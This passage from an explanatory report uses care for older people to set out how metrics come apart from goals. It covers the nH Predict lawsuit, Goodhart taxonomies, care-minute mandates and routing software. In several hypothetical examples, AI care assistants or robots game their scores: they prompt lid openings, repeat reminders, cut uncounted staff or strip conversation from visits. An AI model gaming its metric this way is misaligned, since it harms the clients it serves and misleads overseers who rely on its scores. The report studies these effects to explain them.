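No court has yet decided whether the main allegations are true. In February 2025 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors, and how the company evaluated and paid the staff who made care recommendations. The company may withhold the source code and underlying data. The court expressly postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions at all. According to a 2024 Senate report cited in the order, UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict.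 The timing fits the families' account, but other changes at the insurer could have contributed.

The "90% error rate" often attributed to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the figure can't be taken as the error rate for all denials.

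Official figures provide stronger evidence for a similar concern. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that naviHealth denied 14% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, while insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. Across all 19 insurers in the study, patients or providers appealed only 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). So insurers reversed about 17% of all denials, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong. These figures concern admission, whereas Lokken's case concerns when payment stopped, and they don't show what part nH Predict played.

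In May, the court gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may slip. At a hearing on 1 September, the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer, set a 14 October deadline for the families' experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

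## In what four ways can a metric come apart from its goal?

The forecast that naviHealth's staff reportedly had to match is one example of a number that fails to reflect what it stands for. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen, each with a small mathematical model. One imaginary firm can illustrate all four.

An imaginary firm has built 100 versions of a care assistant, a program that gives people reminders and talks with them at home. It tries each version for a month and sells the one with the highest score. The score is M, for metric, and the good that a version does is G, for goal. The regressional and extremal effects can appear as soon as the firm picks a version by M. The causal effect appears when somebody acts on the world to raise M. The adversarial effect appears when another party with different aims knows that the firm will choose by M. The numbers in this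 example illustrate how each effect works, not how large it is in real products.

### The regressional effect

The simplest model adds random error to the goal:

M = G + error

In a month's trial, the error might come from which clients a version happened to get, or from whether flu was going round. If the versions' true quality and the error each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and the error is independent of quality, the firm can work out what to expect from the winner.

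1. The variances of two unrelated quantities add up. G and the error each have a variance of 1, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. According to Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 5.015. The curve is symmetrical, so the highest draw should be half of this above the average, or about 2.51.
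3. M is 1.41 times as spread out as a standard normal distribution, so the expected winning score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5.
4. G and the error contribute equally to the spread of M, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The winner's expected true value is therefore about 1.8.

Choosing by the score still gained the firm 1.8, since a version picked at random would have an expected true value of 0. But the firm would be wrong to promise customers 3.5, and it will usually have missed the best version, whose true value should be about 2.5.

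Testing more versions improves the choice but also increases how much the score overstates its true value. The best of ten versions would score 2.2 on average and have a true value of 1.1. Going from ten versions to a hundred adds about 0.7 to the true value but 1.4 to the score.

The overstatement is largest when the options hardly differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, simulate a choice between three options, with an error of one standard deviation in each estimate. If all three are equally good, the one that looks best falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the shortfall is 0.07 and the success rate is 98%. The original paper gave 0.22 for the middle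 case because of a simulation error, so the overstatement shrinks more slowly than that paper suggested. Versions of one program that differ only in a few settings are probably close to the first case.

Companies that run many trials know this problem as the winner's curse. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta, the owner of Facebook, describe how product changes that pass a test tend to look better than they are. The basic correction, which they refine, pulls each estimate towards the average:

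corrected score = score × variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of error)

In the example this is 3.5 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or about 1.8 again. As Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency*, such a correction removes the predictable disappointment but doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice. Halving all 100 scores leaves them in the same order. The order can change if the firm tested some versions more thoroughly than others. A score of 3.5 from a short trial with an error variance of 1 shrinks to about 1.8, while a score of 3 from a longer trial with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 2.4. These corrections require the firm to know roughly how much its versions differ in true quality, which is hard to find out from scores alone.

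Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. A blog post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this doesn't feel like what the original law was about. That seems historically right, because Goodhart's central bankers saw a relationship break down. Here the relationship between score and quality is the same before and after the choice, and the firm has misread it. But a council that bought the assistant because of its 3.5 would be just as disappointed.

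### The extremal effect

The extremal effect needs no luck at all. Suppose that the wellbeing a person gets from r reminders a day is:

wellbeing = r − r²/10

The first few reminders help, each further one helps less, and eventually they do more harm than good. The firm has observed only people who get up to three reminders a day. Their wellbeing is 0.9 with one reminder, 1.6 with two and 2.1 with three. An analyst draws a straight line from the origin through the last observation, which gives 0.7 per reminder and is within 0.2 of every observed value. At ten reminders a day, the line predicts a wellbeing of 7, but the true value is 10 − 100/10 = 0, the same as with no reminders.

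Now suppose the 100 versions send from 0.1 to 10 reminders a day, in steps of 0.1, and the firm scores them by the analyst's line. If it compares only the first 30, the top-scoring version sends three a day and gives a wellbeing of 2.1, the best of those 30. If it compares all 100, the top-scoring version sends ten a day and does no good. The best choice would have been five a day, with a wellbeing of 2.5. The firm used the same metric both times, so the worse result came from the wider search.

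Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In model insufficiency, the same relationship holds throughout, but whoever built the metric simplified it too much. The reminders are an example. The gains from the first three were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. A more careful analyst could have avoided the mistake by continuing the pattern, which gives gains of 0.3 and 0.1 from the next two reminders and a loss from the sixth, as the formula does.

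In a change of regime, the pattern changes beyond a certain point, and even careful study of the earlier data would not reveal this. Perhaps the woman unplugs the device at the seventh reminder. Sometimes the measurement changes instead. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. An assistant with a button to acknowledge reminders could have a similar limit. If it reminds the woman twice a day, a press probably means that she has taken her tablet, but if it reminds her ten times a day, she may press the button only to stop the noise.

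Demski and Garrabrant consider the extremal effect harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the metric may seem to work until the search is strong enough to reach unfamiliar cases. For example, a pilot with three reminders a day would have gone well and revealed no problem.

### The causal effect

Suppose next that the firm scores its versions with a pill-box sensor that records only when the lid opens. A woman who manages her medicines well opens the lid at the right times, so lid openings start out as a reasonable sign of this. If the assistant tries to increase lid openings, the result depends on where in this causal chain it acts.

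A settled morning routine makes a woman more likely to open her pill box, and also more likely to eat breakfast and feel well. In a shared-cause intervention, the assistant changes the routine by waking every client at eight and talking each of them through the same morning. This may do them good, and Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the outcome need not be worse. But once everybody has the same routine, the remaining differences in lid openings come mostly from sticky lids and grandchildren opening the boxes. The firm can no longer use the count to tell who is doing well or which version to develop next. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who drills pupils in exam technique, after which two tests may agree less than they used to.

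In an intermediary intervention, the assistant acts on a step between the woman's management of her medicines and the record, in this case opening the lid. It says, "Please open your pill box." She does, and the count of lid openings goes up whether or not she takes the tablet. She often will take it with the box open in front of her, so the harm may be slight. But a firm that chose between versions of the assistant by counting lid openings would prefer this version to one that asked about the tablet and listened to the answer.

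Metric manipulation adds lid openings to the record that never happened. A version might log an opening whenever the client says "yes", or a software fault might count every opening twice. In either case, the extra openings give no information about the client.

The firm may know exactly what its sensor records and still make the count less informative by raising it. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example, in which an engineer has a perfect model of the wind on a site but changes the wind by building many windmills there.

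The causal effect begins when the firm stops only reading the log of lid openings and its assistant starts to produce them. A daughter who refills the box on Sundays also opens the lid. If the firm overlooks this, it will overrate her mother a little, but that only adds error to the score and so worsens the regressional effect.

### The adversarial effect

So far only the firm has made choices. Now suppose a care provider uses the assistant with its clients and keeps the record that a council uses to judge it. The provider's own goal is to need fewer staff hours.

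Manheim and Garrabrant call the first case adversarial misalignment. The council doesn't pay the provider for a high score, but the provider knows that the council will keep whichever version has the best record. Their model has two lines:

council's score = council's goal + X

provider's measure = provider's goal × X

Here X is anything that moves the score without serving the council's goal, such as generous record-keeping. The provider arranges for generous records to accompany the versions that save it the most staff time. Suppose that the 50 versions with the lowest staffing are neither better nor worse for the client than the others. If the provider rounds up their scores by one point, which is less than one standard deviation, the council will pick one of them roughly seven times in eight, as the provider wanted, even though it chooses strictly by its own metric.

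In the second case, the cobra effect, the council creates the problem by paying for the score, which adds the metric to the provider's existing goal. The name comes from a story about colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly untrue. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to claim it. Say the council pays £2 for every recorded check on a client, an honest check costs £3 in staff time, and a false entry costs 5p. The provider loses £1 on an honest check and makes £1.95 on a false one. If the council raised the payment to £4, an honest check would make £1, but a false one would make £3.95. As long as the provider controls the record, raising the payment cannot make honest checks more profitable than false ones.

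A cobra effect can happen without anyone lying. If the council rewards a good month, the provider can try 100 versions of its AI caregiver and report only the best one's results. Every figure in the report would be correct, but the results would still show a regressional effect that the council's payment had encouraged.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also criticizes "adversarial" as too broad to be a useful category. The category is broad, since the provider can cause any of the other three effects, but it should stay separate because the provider adapts. A longer trial reduces the effect of luck, but a provider can still behave well only until the trial ends. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about timing. They add that the adversary doesn't have to be a person or a company, because a search through a large enough range of programs may find one that follows an adversarial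 strategy.

### When does more selection do harm?

Tighter selection always brought some real improvement in the best-of-100 calculation, but eventually eliminated all improvement in the reminder example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that even purely random error can eliminate all improvement, depending on its tail, the part of the distribution far from the average.

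The bell curve has a light tail, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly. An error of more than six standard deviations in the version's favour occurs about once in a billion draws. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare much more slowly. One example in the paper uses a power law in which an error twice as large is only about 5.7 times rarer.

If the pill box has a fault, the firm can do better by testing fewer versions. Suppose exactly one of the 100 versions triggers a bug that adds 50 points to its score, regardless of its quality. If the firm tests all 100, that version wins, and its expected true value is 0, no better than a random pick. If the firm tests only ten, chosen at random, it has a 90% chance of leaving out the faulty version. If it does leave it out, the winner has an expected true value of 1.1.

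El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that the error is independent of the goal, then examine what happens as the chooser selects a smaller top fraction of candidates by score. With normal errors, the score becomes less informative among the top candidates, but extremely slowly. When the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal rises to a plateau, after which further selection has no benefit. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. When the error follows a power law, the goal first rises and then falls back towards the average of all the candidates, so further selection does harm, which they call the strong form.

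The harm arises because, under a power law, a version that needs a larger error to reach a given score tends to exceed that score by more. With the power law above and a threshold score of 10, versions with a true value of 1 need an error of at least 9 to reach the threshold, and those that do score 16 on average. Versions with a true value of 0 need an error of at least 10, and those that reach the threshold average 16.7. Among versions that reach the threshold, the worse ones therefore have the higher expected score.

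They also give a rough rule for how selective one can safely be under such errors. If the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and choosing the top 1%, as the firm does with its 100 versions, needs a correlation of about 0.99995. The firm's score has a correlation of only 0.71 with true quality, so the rule would allow no selection. Yet with normal errors, selecting on a score with the same correlation did no harm. The correlation is therefore little help in judging whether it is safe to choose the top scorer unless one also knows something about the tail.

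An extreme score is more likely to reflect real quality if the goal also has a heavy tail, meaning that a few versions are truly far better than the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the goal and the error both follow power laws, and the error has the heavier tail. The reversal appears only when the chooser keeps about one candidate in four million.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reach a similar conclusion. If the metric's error is independent of the goal and sufficiently heavy-tailed, stricter selection eventually leaves the goal's expected value where it would have been with no selection. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value keeps rising. They also examined two models that developers use to score chatbots' answers in training. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test,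 on 30,000 sequences of random text, was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but they tested only one small and one medium-sized model, neither built for care.

### Strong, weak and benign forms

In practice, goal and error are often related. A care assistant that ignores a client's wishes can repeat a reminder until she acknowledges it, so the least considerate versions may also have the most inflated scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent and defines the possible outcomes as follows.

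| Form | What happens as selection by the metric tightens |
|---|---|
| None | The metric stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The metric stops being informative, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

When goal and error are both normal, they get the benign form. Above a high threshold m, the expected goal is approximately:

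expected goal = m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if good versions also tend to be lucky. Setting a and b to 1 and c to 0 gives the half from the best-of-100 calculation. If the goal varies more than the error, with a = 2 and b = 1, its share of the score is 67% when the two are unrelated. It rises to 75% when c is −0.5 and falls to about 63% when c is 0.5. For the firm, the benign form means that its few top-scoring versions are all likely to be good, but the score can hardly tell it which of them is best.

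They also construct an example of the strong form. The goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and large errors occur with small values of the goal. At one setting of the model, choosing only candidates with a score above 20 lowers the expected goal to about 0.0025. At another, where the error has a lighter tail, the expected goal falls to about 0.001. Because the lighter tail gives the worse result here, the rule that heavy tails are dangerous is unreliable when the goal and error are related.

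The two papers use "strong" differently. In the 2024 paper, it includes cases where the goal rises and then falls back to the average. Under the 2025 definitions, that outcome is weak, and the strong form leaves the client with the worst result the model allows. If a firm's goal fell back to the average, its 100 trials would have been wasted, but its customers would be no worse off than with a version picked at random.

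El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a related case, in which an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what she has already seen. They scored 100,000 versions of the algorithm with a measure that underestimated this drift. The measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best version's true satisfaction was 56,539. They say this is not compelling evidence about real systems. But a companion device that picks music for a lonely man also influences what he will ask for next, and a test on last year's requests would not detect that influence.

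*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the heavy-tail result to general-purpose AI and argues that hard optimisation increasingly selects systems in which the error far outweighs the goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will do worse than one acting on no information, unless its designers give it an astronomical amount of information about what they want. It also shows that a proxy can still improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A program that reminds people to take their tablets is far less capable than the agent in the proof, so the second result is more relevant to it, though that result doesn't show how much capability is too much.

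### What the models assume, and why the effects combine

All these models treat the goal as a single, fixed number for each version. A real assistant may suit one client and upset another, and a single number can make it harder to see what the metric leaves out, such as companionship. The results on tails describe what happens as selection becomes ever stricter, but a firm compares only 100 versions, or perhaps 10,000. A hundred trials are also too few to show what the tail looks like, because the errors that matter most are rare. So although the models explain well how a metric can fail, they are poor at predicting when a particular one will.

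They also take the effects one at a time, although Manheim and Garrabrant note that the effects often occur together. Suppose version 73 wins because it has the most lid openings. It had an easy month, because none of its clients went into hospital. It sends nine reminders a day, and it asks people to open the box rather than to take their tablets. The provider wants to keep its contract, so it counts Sunday refills as openings. The firm was looking for the highest total, and anything that adds to the total makes a version more likely to win, including each of these four faults.

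To extend the earlier calculation, let the score be the goal plus four unrelated errors, one for each effect, with each of the five having a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 5, so the top scorer out of 100 should score about 5.6, and only a fifth of that, 1.1, is true quality. Real errors would not be so separate or equal, but it is clear enough that each additional way to score well without doing good increases the share of the winning score that comes from error.

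According to Demski and Garrabrant, as optimisation gets stronger the effects tend to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. They warn against assuming that solving some of them solves the whole problem. Repeating the trial, for example, would correct only for luck. Version 73 would have an ordinary month, and its expected score would fall from 5.6 to 4.5. It would still send nine reminders a day and ask people to open the box, the provider would still count the refills, and the second score would still be four times the version's true quality.

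## What happens when an AI is judged by minutes and tasks?

Councils that buy care visits and governments that set minimum staffing levels treat minutes as something to deliver, so they prefer more of them. Route planners and managers who count tasks per hour prefer fewer, because they treat minutes as something to save. The imaginary firm with 100 versions of a care assistant would pick a slow version by the first standard and a hurried one by the second, without learning in either case what the client got out of the time.

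### Buying care by the minute in England

Time-and-task care usually comes in 15-minute blocks, according to *New models of homecare and re-ablement* from IMPACT, a British centre that promotes the use of evidence in social care. Its evidence review found that workers under this system tend to do care to people rather than with them. Councils keep buying it partly because they can easily check whether a worker finished the tasks and pay accordingly. Workers from BelleVie, a provider in the project, arrive without a set list of tasks and ask the client what she wants to do that day, which a council would find much harder to put in a contract.

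The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which sets standards for care in England, considers most short visits a risk to safety and dignity. In *Quality statement 4*, NICE asks for visits of at least 30 minutes. Visits can be shorter only if the client already knows the worker, the visit is part of a wider package of support, and there is enough time to do a specific task or check that the client is safe and well. NICE adds that people with cognitive impairments may need longer, for instance to eat and drink.

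NICE also suggests tracking the share of visits that last 30 minutes or more. A council could raise that figure without improving care. If it merged a client's two 15-minute visits into one of 30 minutes, it would score 100%, but she would go without help at lunchtime. Alongside this measure, NICE suggests asking people whether they are satisfied with the length of their visits and how they feel about the way workers treat them. Their answers would probably reveal the problem.

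Oldham's contract pays £25.00 an hour for the exact minutes logged, up to the visit length the council commissioned. A worker who leaves a 30-minute visit five minutes early reduces the provider's income from £12.50 to £10.42, a difference of £2.08. Five minutes of her time at the National Living Wage of £12.71 an hour cost about £1.06, before the provider's other costs, so the provider gains if she stays. It earns nothing more after the thirtieth minute unless the council agrees. The provider therefore has a financial incentive to make the visit last exactly half an hour, whether the client needs 20 minutes or 40.

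A council has a decent reason to pay only for the minutes logged. If it paid £12.50 for every half-hour visit regardless of the log, a provider could have workers leave after 15 minutes and fit in another client. But paying by the exact minute also moves risk to the provider, as Townson points out, because travel and waiting cost the same when a visit ends early. She puts the full cost of a half-hour visit at £18.19, or £36.38 an hour, an estimate from an association that represents providers. On 31 August 2026, Redcar and Cleveland Council replaced its 15-minute minimum payment with payment for exact minutes. At its rate for short calls, £26.24 an hour, a 12-minute visit now earns £5.25 instead of the £6.56 it would earn under the old minimum. Paying by the minute also gives providers a motive to log minutes that nobody worked.

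Townson also complains that payment by the minute penalises providers for helping people to need less care. A provider that helps a client recover, or settles a worry by telephone, loses the income from the visits it avoids. Dorset Council's programme, which Socitm's *Home care optimisation* describes, allows some virtual visits, but a contract like Oldham's would discourage providers from offering them. A provider would likewise lose income if its AI caregiver taught people to manage their own mornings. Townson's two complaints are partly in tension, though, because if a visit in Oldham costs £18.19 and earns £12.50, a provider might be better off without it. The provider loses money by dropping a visit only if doing so saves less than the fee, for example because it has already committed to the worker's wages.

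Counting tasks would distort an AI caregiver's behavior in another way. NHS England describes a tool from the home care company Cera that suggests next actions to a worker during a visit, based on the last visit's report and the client's recent health. This could help a worker who has never met the client. But if Cera judged the tool by how many suggestions workers completed, the tool would score best by suggesting quick tasks that workers would have done anyway. There is no evidence that Cera judges the tool this way. The University of York, in describing its own evaluation of home care software, notes that there is little independent evidence about such systems.

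### Australia's mandated care minutes

Australia has gone further than England by legally requiring residential homes to provide a minimum number of care minutes. From 1 October 2023, homes had to provide an average of at least 200 minutes of care per resident per day, including 40 from a registered nurse, according to the national auditor, ANAO. The targets have since risen to 215 and 44 minutes.

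At first the government paid homes for the extra staff whether or not the homes hired them. Only 36% of homes met both targets in the first three months of the mandate, according to *Most aged care homes are falling short of minimum care standards*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who analyse the sector's finances. Homes made an average surplus on direct care of more than A$13 per resident per day, which some used to cover losses on other services such as food and cleaning.

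Compliance has risen since then. It was 45% in July to September 2024, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes coming to care minutes funding* (2026), and 60% a year later, according to Egan's *Two months from penalties, 1,000 aged care homes non-compliant over care minutes* (2026). *The Board Pack Q3 FY26* (2026), a briefing for the sector, reports that about two-thirds of metropolitan providers met both targets in October to December 2025.

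That quarter was the first to affect payment. Since April 2026, metropolitan homes have received part of their funding as a supplement that depends on the minutes they reported two quarters earlier. The rate is at most A$34.26 per resident per day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Care minutes supplement for residential aged care*, and falls to zero for a home that delivers less than 85% of both targets. For a home with 100 residents, the maximum is about A$312,000 over a 91-day quarter. The government took this money out of the homes' basic funding, so the supplement in effect penalises homes that miss the targets. The penalty may not always be big enough, as The Weekly SOURCE, a trade outlet, reported that some operators could lose funding but save on wages.

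So the mandate and the funding behind it have probably brought residents more time with care staff. It is harder to say whether residents' lives improved, because homes may have given up other things to reach the targets. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Care time reporting assessments for residential aged care* states that only the time of registered nurses, enrolled nurses (who have a shorter training) and personal care workers counts, which excludes the lifestyle staff who run music sessions, games and outings.

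The nurses' union, ANMF (2024), accused some providers of reclassifying lifestyle staff as personal care workers, or cutting them, to reach the target. HelloCare (2024) reported a survey of 139 therapists and lifestyle staff by the recreational therapists' association, in which 36% said employers had asked them to take on other roles or get further qualifications, including in personal care, which would let their time count toward the target. The survey dates from December 2022, after the government had begun to fund the minutes but before they became compulsory. Both bodies represent staff who could lose their jobs, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so 36% is a poor estimate for the whole sector, though the survey is still good evidence that the practice existed.

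*Submission by the Australian Nursing and Midwifery Federation* (2024) cites quarterly financial reports showing that enrolled nurses' minutes fell after the mandate. It also says that employers asked some enrolled nurses to reclassify as care workers and seldom replaced those who left. This would make financial sense, because a minute of an enrolled nurse's care counted the same towards the total target as a minute from a lower-paid care worker.

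Neither substitution requires a false record. If a former lifestyle worker spends the afternoon washing residents, the minutes she reports are true, but the residents lose activities such as piano playing. This is a causal Goodhart effect, because the total rises without providing much of what residents value. Egan's *Nurses' union launches aged care review* reports that the union has since alleged further gaming and begun a national review. The government now requires audits, partly to protect against misreporting, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Audit requirements for care minutes performance statement* (2026). An audit can catch invented minutes but would not flag a correctly recorded swap of staff.

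None of this evidence involves AI, but a program that drew up a home's roster could easily repeat the pattern. If it were told to meet both targets at the lowest wage cost, it would first cut staff whose time isn't counted, then replace enrolled nurses with care workers. It could do this without intending to cheat, because its instructions would give no value to the piano.

Providers can also charge extra for company. The Australian provider Uniting offered residents a monthly hour of conversation with a care worker for A$66, according to UA.News' *Opal introduces paid packages at 148 Australian aged care facilities* (2026), which relays an ABC News report. Uniting said it was reviewing the package. No evidence links the offer to care minutes, but it shows how easily a provider can separate conversation from publicly funded care.

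### Cutting travel in Bristol

Software that plans home care rounds is designed to save time, and it already does this very well. A worker can visit three clients in six different orders, and 14 clients in about 87 billion. The research briefing *Are nurses wasting their time on the road?* reports that an ordinary laptop can find the shortest route to 14 patients in milliseconds.

The best-known English trial ran in Bristol and Cornwall from March 2022 to May 2023 (Health Innovation West of England, *Domiciliary workforce challenge*). It used software from Procomp, a Finnish company whose systems organise around 75% of Finland's retail food distribution. Townson reports that in one scenario modelled for Bristol, where the council gave the work to fewer providers, each with its own zone, the same visits would need 35% fewer care workers and 65% less mileage. *Home Care Optimisation* (McDermott,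 2024), a presentation by the trial's programme manager, gives figures for what appears to be the same scenario. Over 10,500 visits, travel fell from 13,800 miles to 4,700, and clients gained 300 hours of service, or nearly two minutes a visit, because the new plans left workers enough time to travel.

These results come from a computer model, so they show what is possible rather than what happened. They also reflect the programme's aims, which West of England AHSN's *Testing the potential of AI logistics technology* lists as less travel, more capacity and better working lives for staff. The organisers hoped continuity would follow. McDermott's results for the scenario include miles, workers and hours, but not how many different workers each client would meet, whether she would keep the one she knows, or whether the new visit time would suit her.

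Continuity was already poor under the old rounds. McDermott shows one client whose plan had nine workers between Monday and Friday, and he found start times that varied by up to four hours. In Healthwatch's *Discussions on Home Care*, unpaid carers in the Bristol area also complained about the number of different workers. Smaller zones with steadier teams could well improve this. But during the changeover, clients whose provider did not win their street would lose all their regular carers at once, and a score based on miles would reflect only the reduction in travel.

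In another part of the trial, the starting seven-day plan took 2,480 miles. When the software could move each visit by up to 45 minutes either way, mileage fell by 33% and the plan released about 20% more capacity. When it could place visits anywhere within broad morning, lunch, tea and bedtime periods, mileage fell by 39% and the extra capacity rose to about 34%. More capacity matters a great deal to people who have no care, and Dorset Council began its own programme because many residents could not get a care package. But flexible visit times are worse for people like Clare, who missed her day centre because a carer came too early.

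A planner can tell the software to protect continuity and preferred times, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give them. If the score includes no penalty for changing a client's carer, the program will make the change to save a tenth of a mile of travel.

### Why the unmeasured part of care loses out

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard explanation, called the multitask model, in 1991. A worker divides her effort between two tasks, and her employer can measure only one. In the simplest version, both tasks tire her equally, she has no preference between them, and she will put in a reasonable amount of effort without a bonus. If the employer then pays any bonus, however small, for the measured task, she moves all her effort to it.

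Suppose a care worker divides a half-hour visit between practical tasks and conversation, and her employer can measure only the tasks. Suppose also that the value of the visit is the minutes spent on tasks multiplied by the minutes of conversation, so neither is any use without the other. If she splits her time evenly, the value is 15 × 15 = 225. If her employer pays her a bonus of a penny per minute of tasks, she spends the whole visit on them, and the value is 30 × 0 = 0. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the employer should pay a flat wage with no bonus.

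Real workers are rarely so indifferent. Susan's regular carer found time to chat within the same half-hour as everyone else, presumably because she liked to, and a small bonus would probably not have stopped her. An AI caregiver trained only on completed tasks would have no such tendency to chat unless its developers had instilled it by other means. Developers can't copy the flat wage, because training by reward needs some number to increase, but they can leave the task count out of that number.

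*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a robot keeps improving an incomplete score for as long as it can. In the model, a person's wellbeing increases with each of several attributes of her life, but limited resources prevent her from having unlimited amounts of all of them. The robot's score covers only some of these attributes, and its designers never change the score.

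The paper's example is a website that recommends content, but the arithmetic also works for care. Suppose care involves four goods: tasks, punctuality, conversation and the client's own abilities. Only the first two are scored. Wellbeing is the sum of all four, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The client starts with 1 unit of each scored good and 7 of each unscored one.

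| Each scored good | Each unscored good | Robot's score | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first gains in the score help her, because her care had been late and patchy. After the second row, each further gain harms her, and by the last row she is worse off than at the start. The score rises throughout, so a council that watched only the score would see steady progress.

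The first theorem explains the last row. If the robot's changes settle into a final state, every unscored attribute must be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could still cut a little conversation, use the time for tasks and raise its score.

The second theorem gives two conditions for the result to be arbitrarily bad. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each good is worth less, relative to the resources it takes, the more of it a person has. Second, at least one unscored attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the example, no good can fall below 0, so wellbeing never drops below 14.14. In care, the limit depends on the good. At worst, a half-hour visit contains no conversation, while months of unnecessary help can leave a woman unable to dress herself, perhaps permanently.

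The theorems also assume that the robot pursues its score to the limit, which a program that rearranges one week's rota within fixed rules does not do. Improving one good requires sacrificing another only when no slack remains. Bristol's rounds included so much unnecessary travel time that the model could cut mileage and lengthen visits at once, so they are closer to the first row of the table than the third.

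Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways to avoid the loss. The first is to require the robot to leave every unscored attribute unchanged. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, but designers would have to protect a long list of things they may not have thought of. The second is to keep changing the score. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra wellbeing from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources it uses. In the example, sensitivity is 1 ÷ (2 × amount), so it starts at 0.5 for the scored goods and about 0.07 for the unscored ones. In the second row it is 0.1 for all four, and an attentive person would stop the robot there. For this to work, the robot must not waste resources and must change things slowly enough for people to react.

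### Who does up the buttons?

Suppose a robot helps a woman with stiff fingers get dressed. It can do everything itself in 10 minutes, or let her do the buttons and finish in 20. Suppose also that buttoning her clothes every day keeps her able to do it.

| What the robot is paid or scored on | 10 minutes, robot does everything | 20 minutes, she does the buttons | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
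| £5 per person dressed, with others waiting | £30 an hour | £15 an hour | To do everything |
| £25 an hour, for a visit of up to 20 minutes | £4.17 | £8.33 | To take 20 minutes |
| One point if she does the buttons herself | 0 | 1 | To let her do them |

If the robot's owner is paid per task, her slowness costs the owner money. In an hour, the robot could dress six people if it did everything for them, or three if it waited for them. If she were its only client, either method would earn £5, and the payment would give the owner no reason to hurry her.

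Payment per minute appears to reward the robot for letting her do up her own buttons, but only because that takes longer. The robot would earn the same £8.33 by dressing her slowly itself. If the council had commissioned only a 10-minute visit, the robot would earn £4.17 either way and have no reason to wait for her. If she improved enough to dress alone, it would earn nothing.

Scoring retained ability gives the best answer on most mornings, and it is the only one of the three rules that rewards the robot when she does the buttons herself. It is also the least flexible on a bad day. If her hands hurt, or a taxi is waiting to take her to her sister's, the robot still gets its point only if she struggles through the buttons. A provider paid on the same score would prefer clients whose fingers were likely to stay nimble. Under NICE's *Home Care Guideline*, councils should make sure that support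 focuses on what people "can or would like to do" to stay independent. Testing her fingers can show whether she is able to do the buttons, but finding out whether she would like to do them today requires asking her.

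## What happens when an AI is rewarded for medicines taken?

The woman in the invented home visit swallowed two tablets while her care worker watched, so her chart showed that she had taken everything due that day. The tablets help her only if the drug works for her and the benefit is still worth the side effects. Each measure of adherence records one step between prescription and benefit, and anyone who uses the figure has to assume that the other steps happened.

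| Step | What records it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Dispensed | Pharmacy claim | Whether anyone opened the packet |
| Box opened | Sensor in the lid or cap | Whether a tablet came out |
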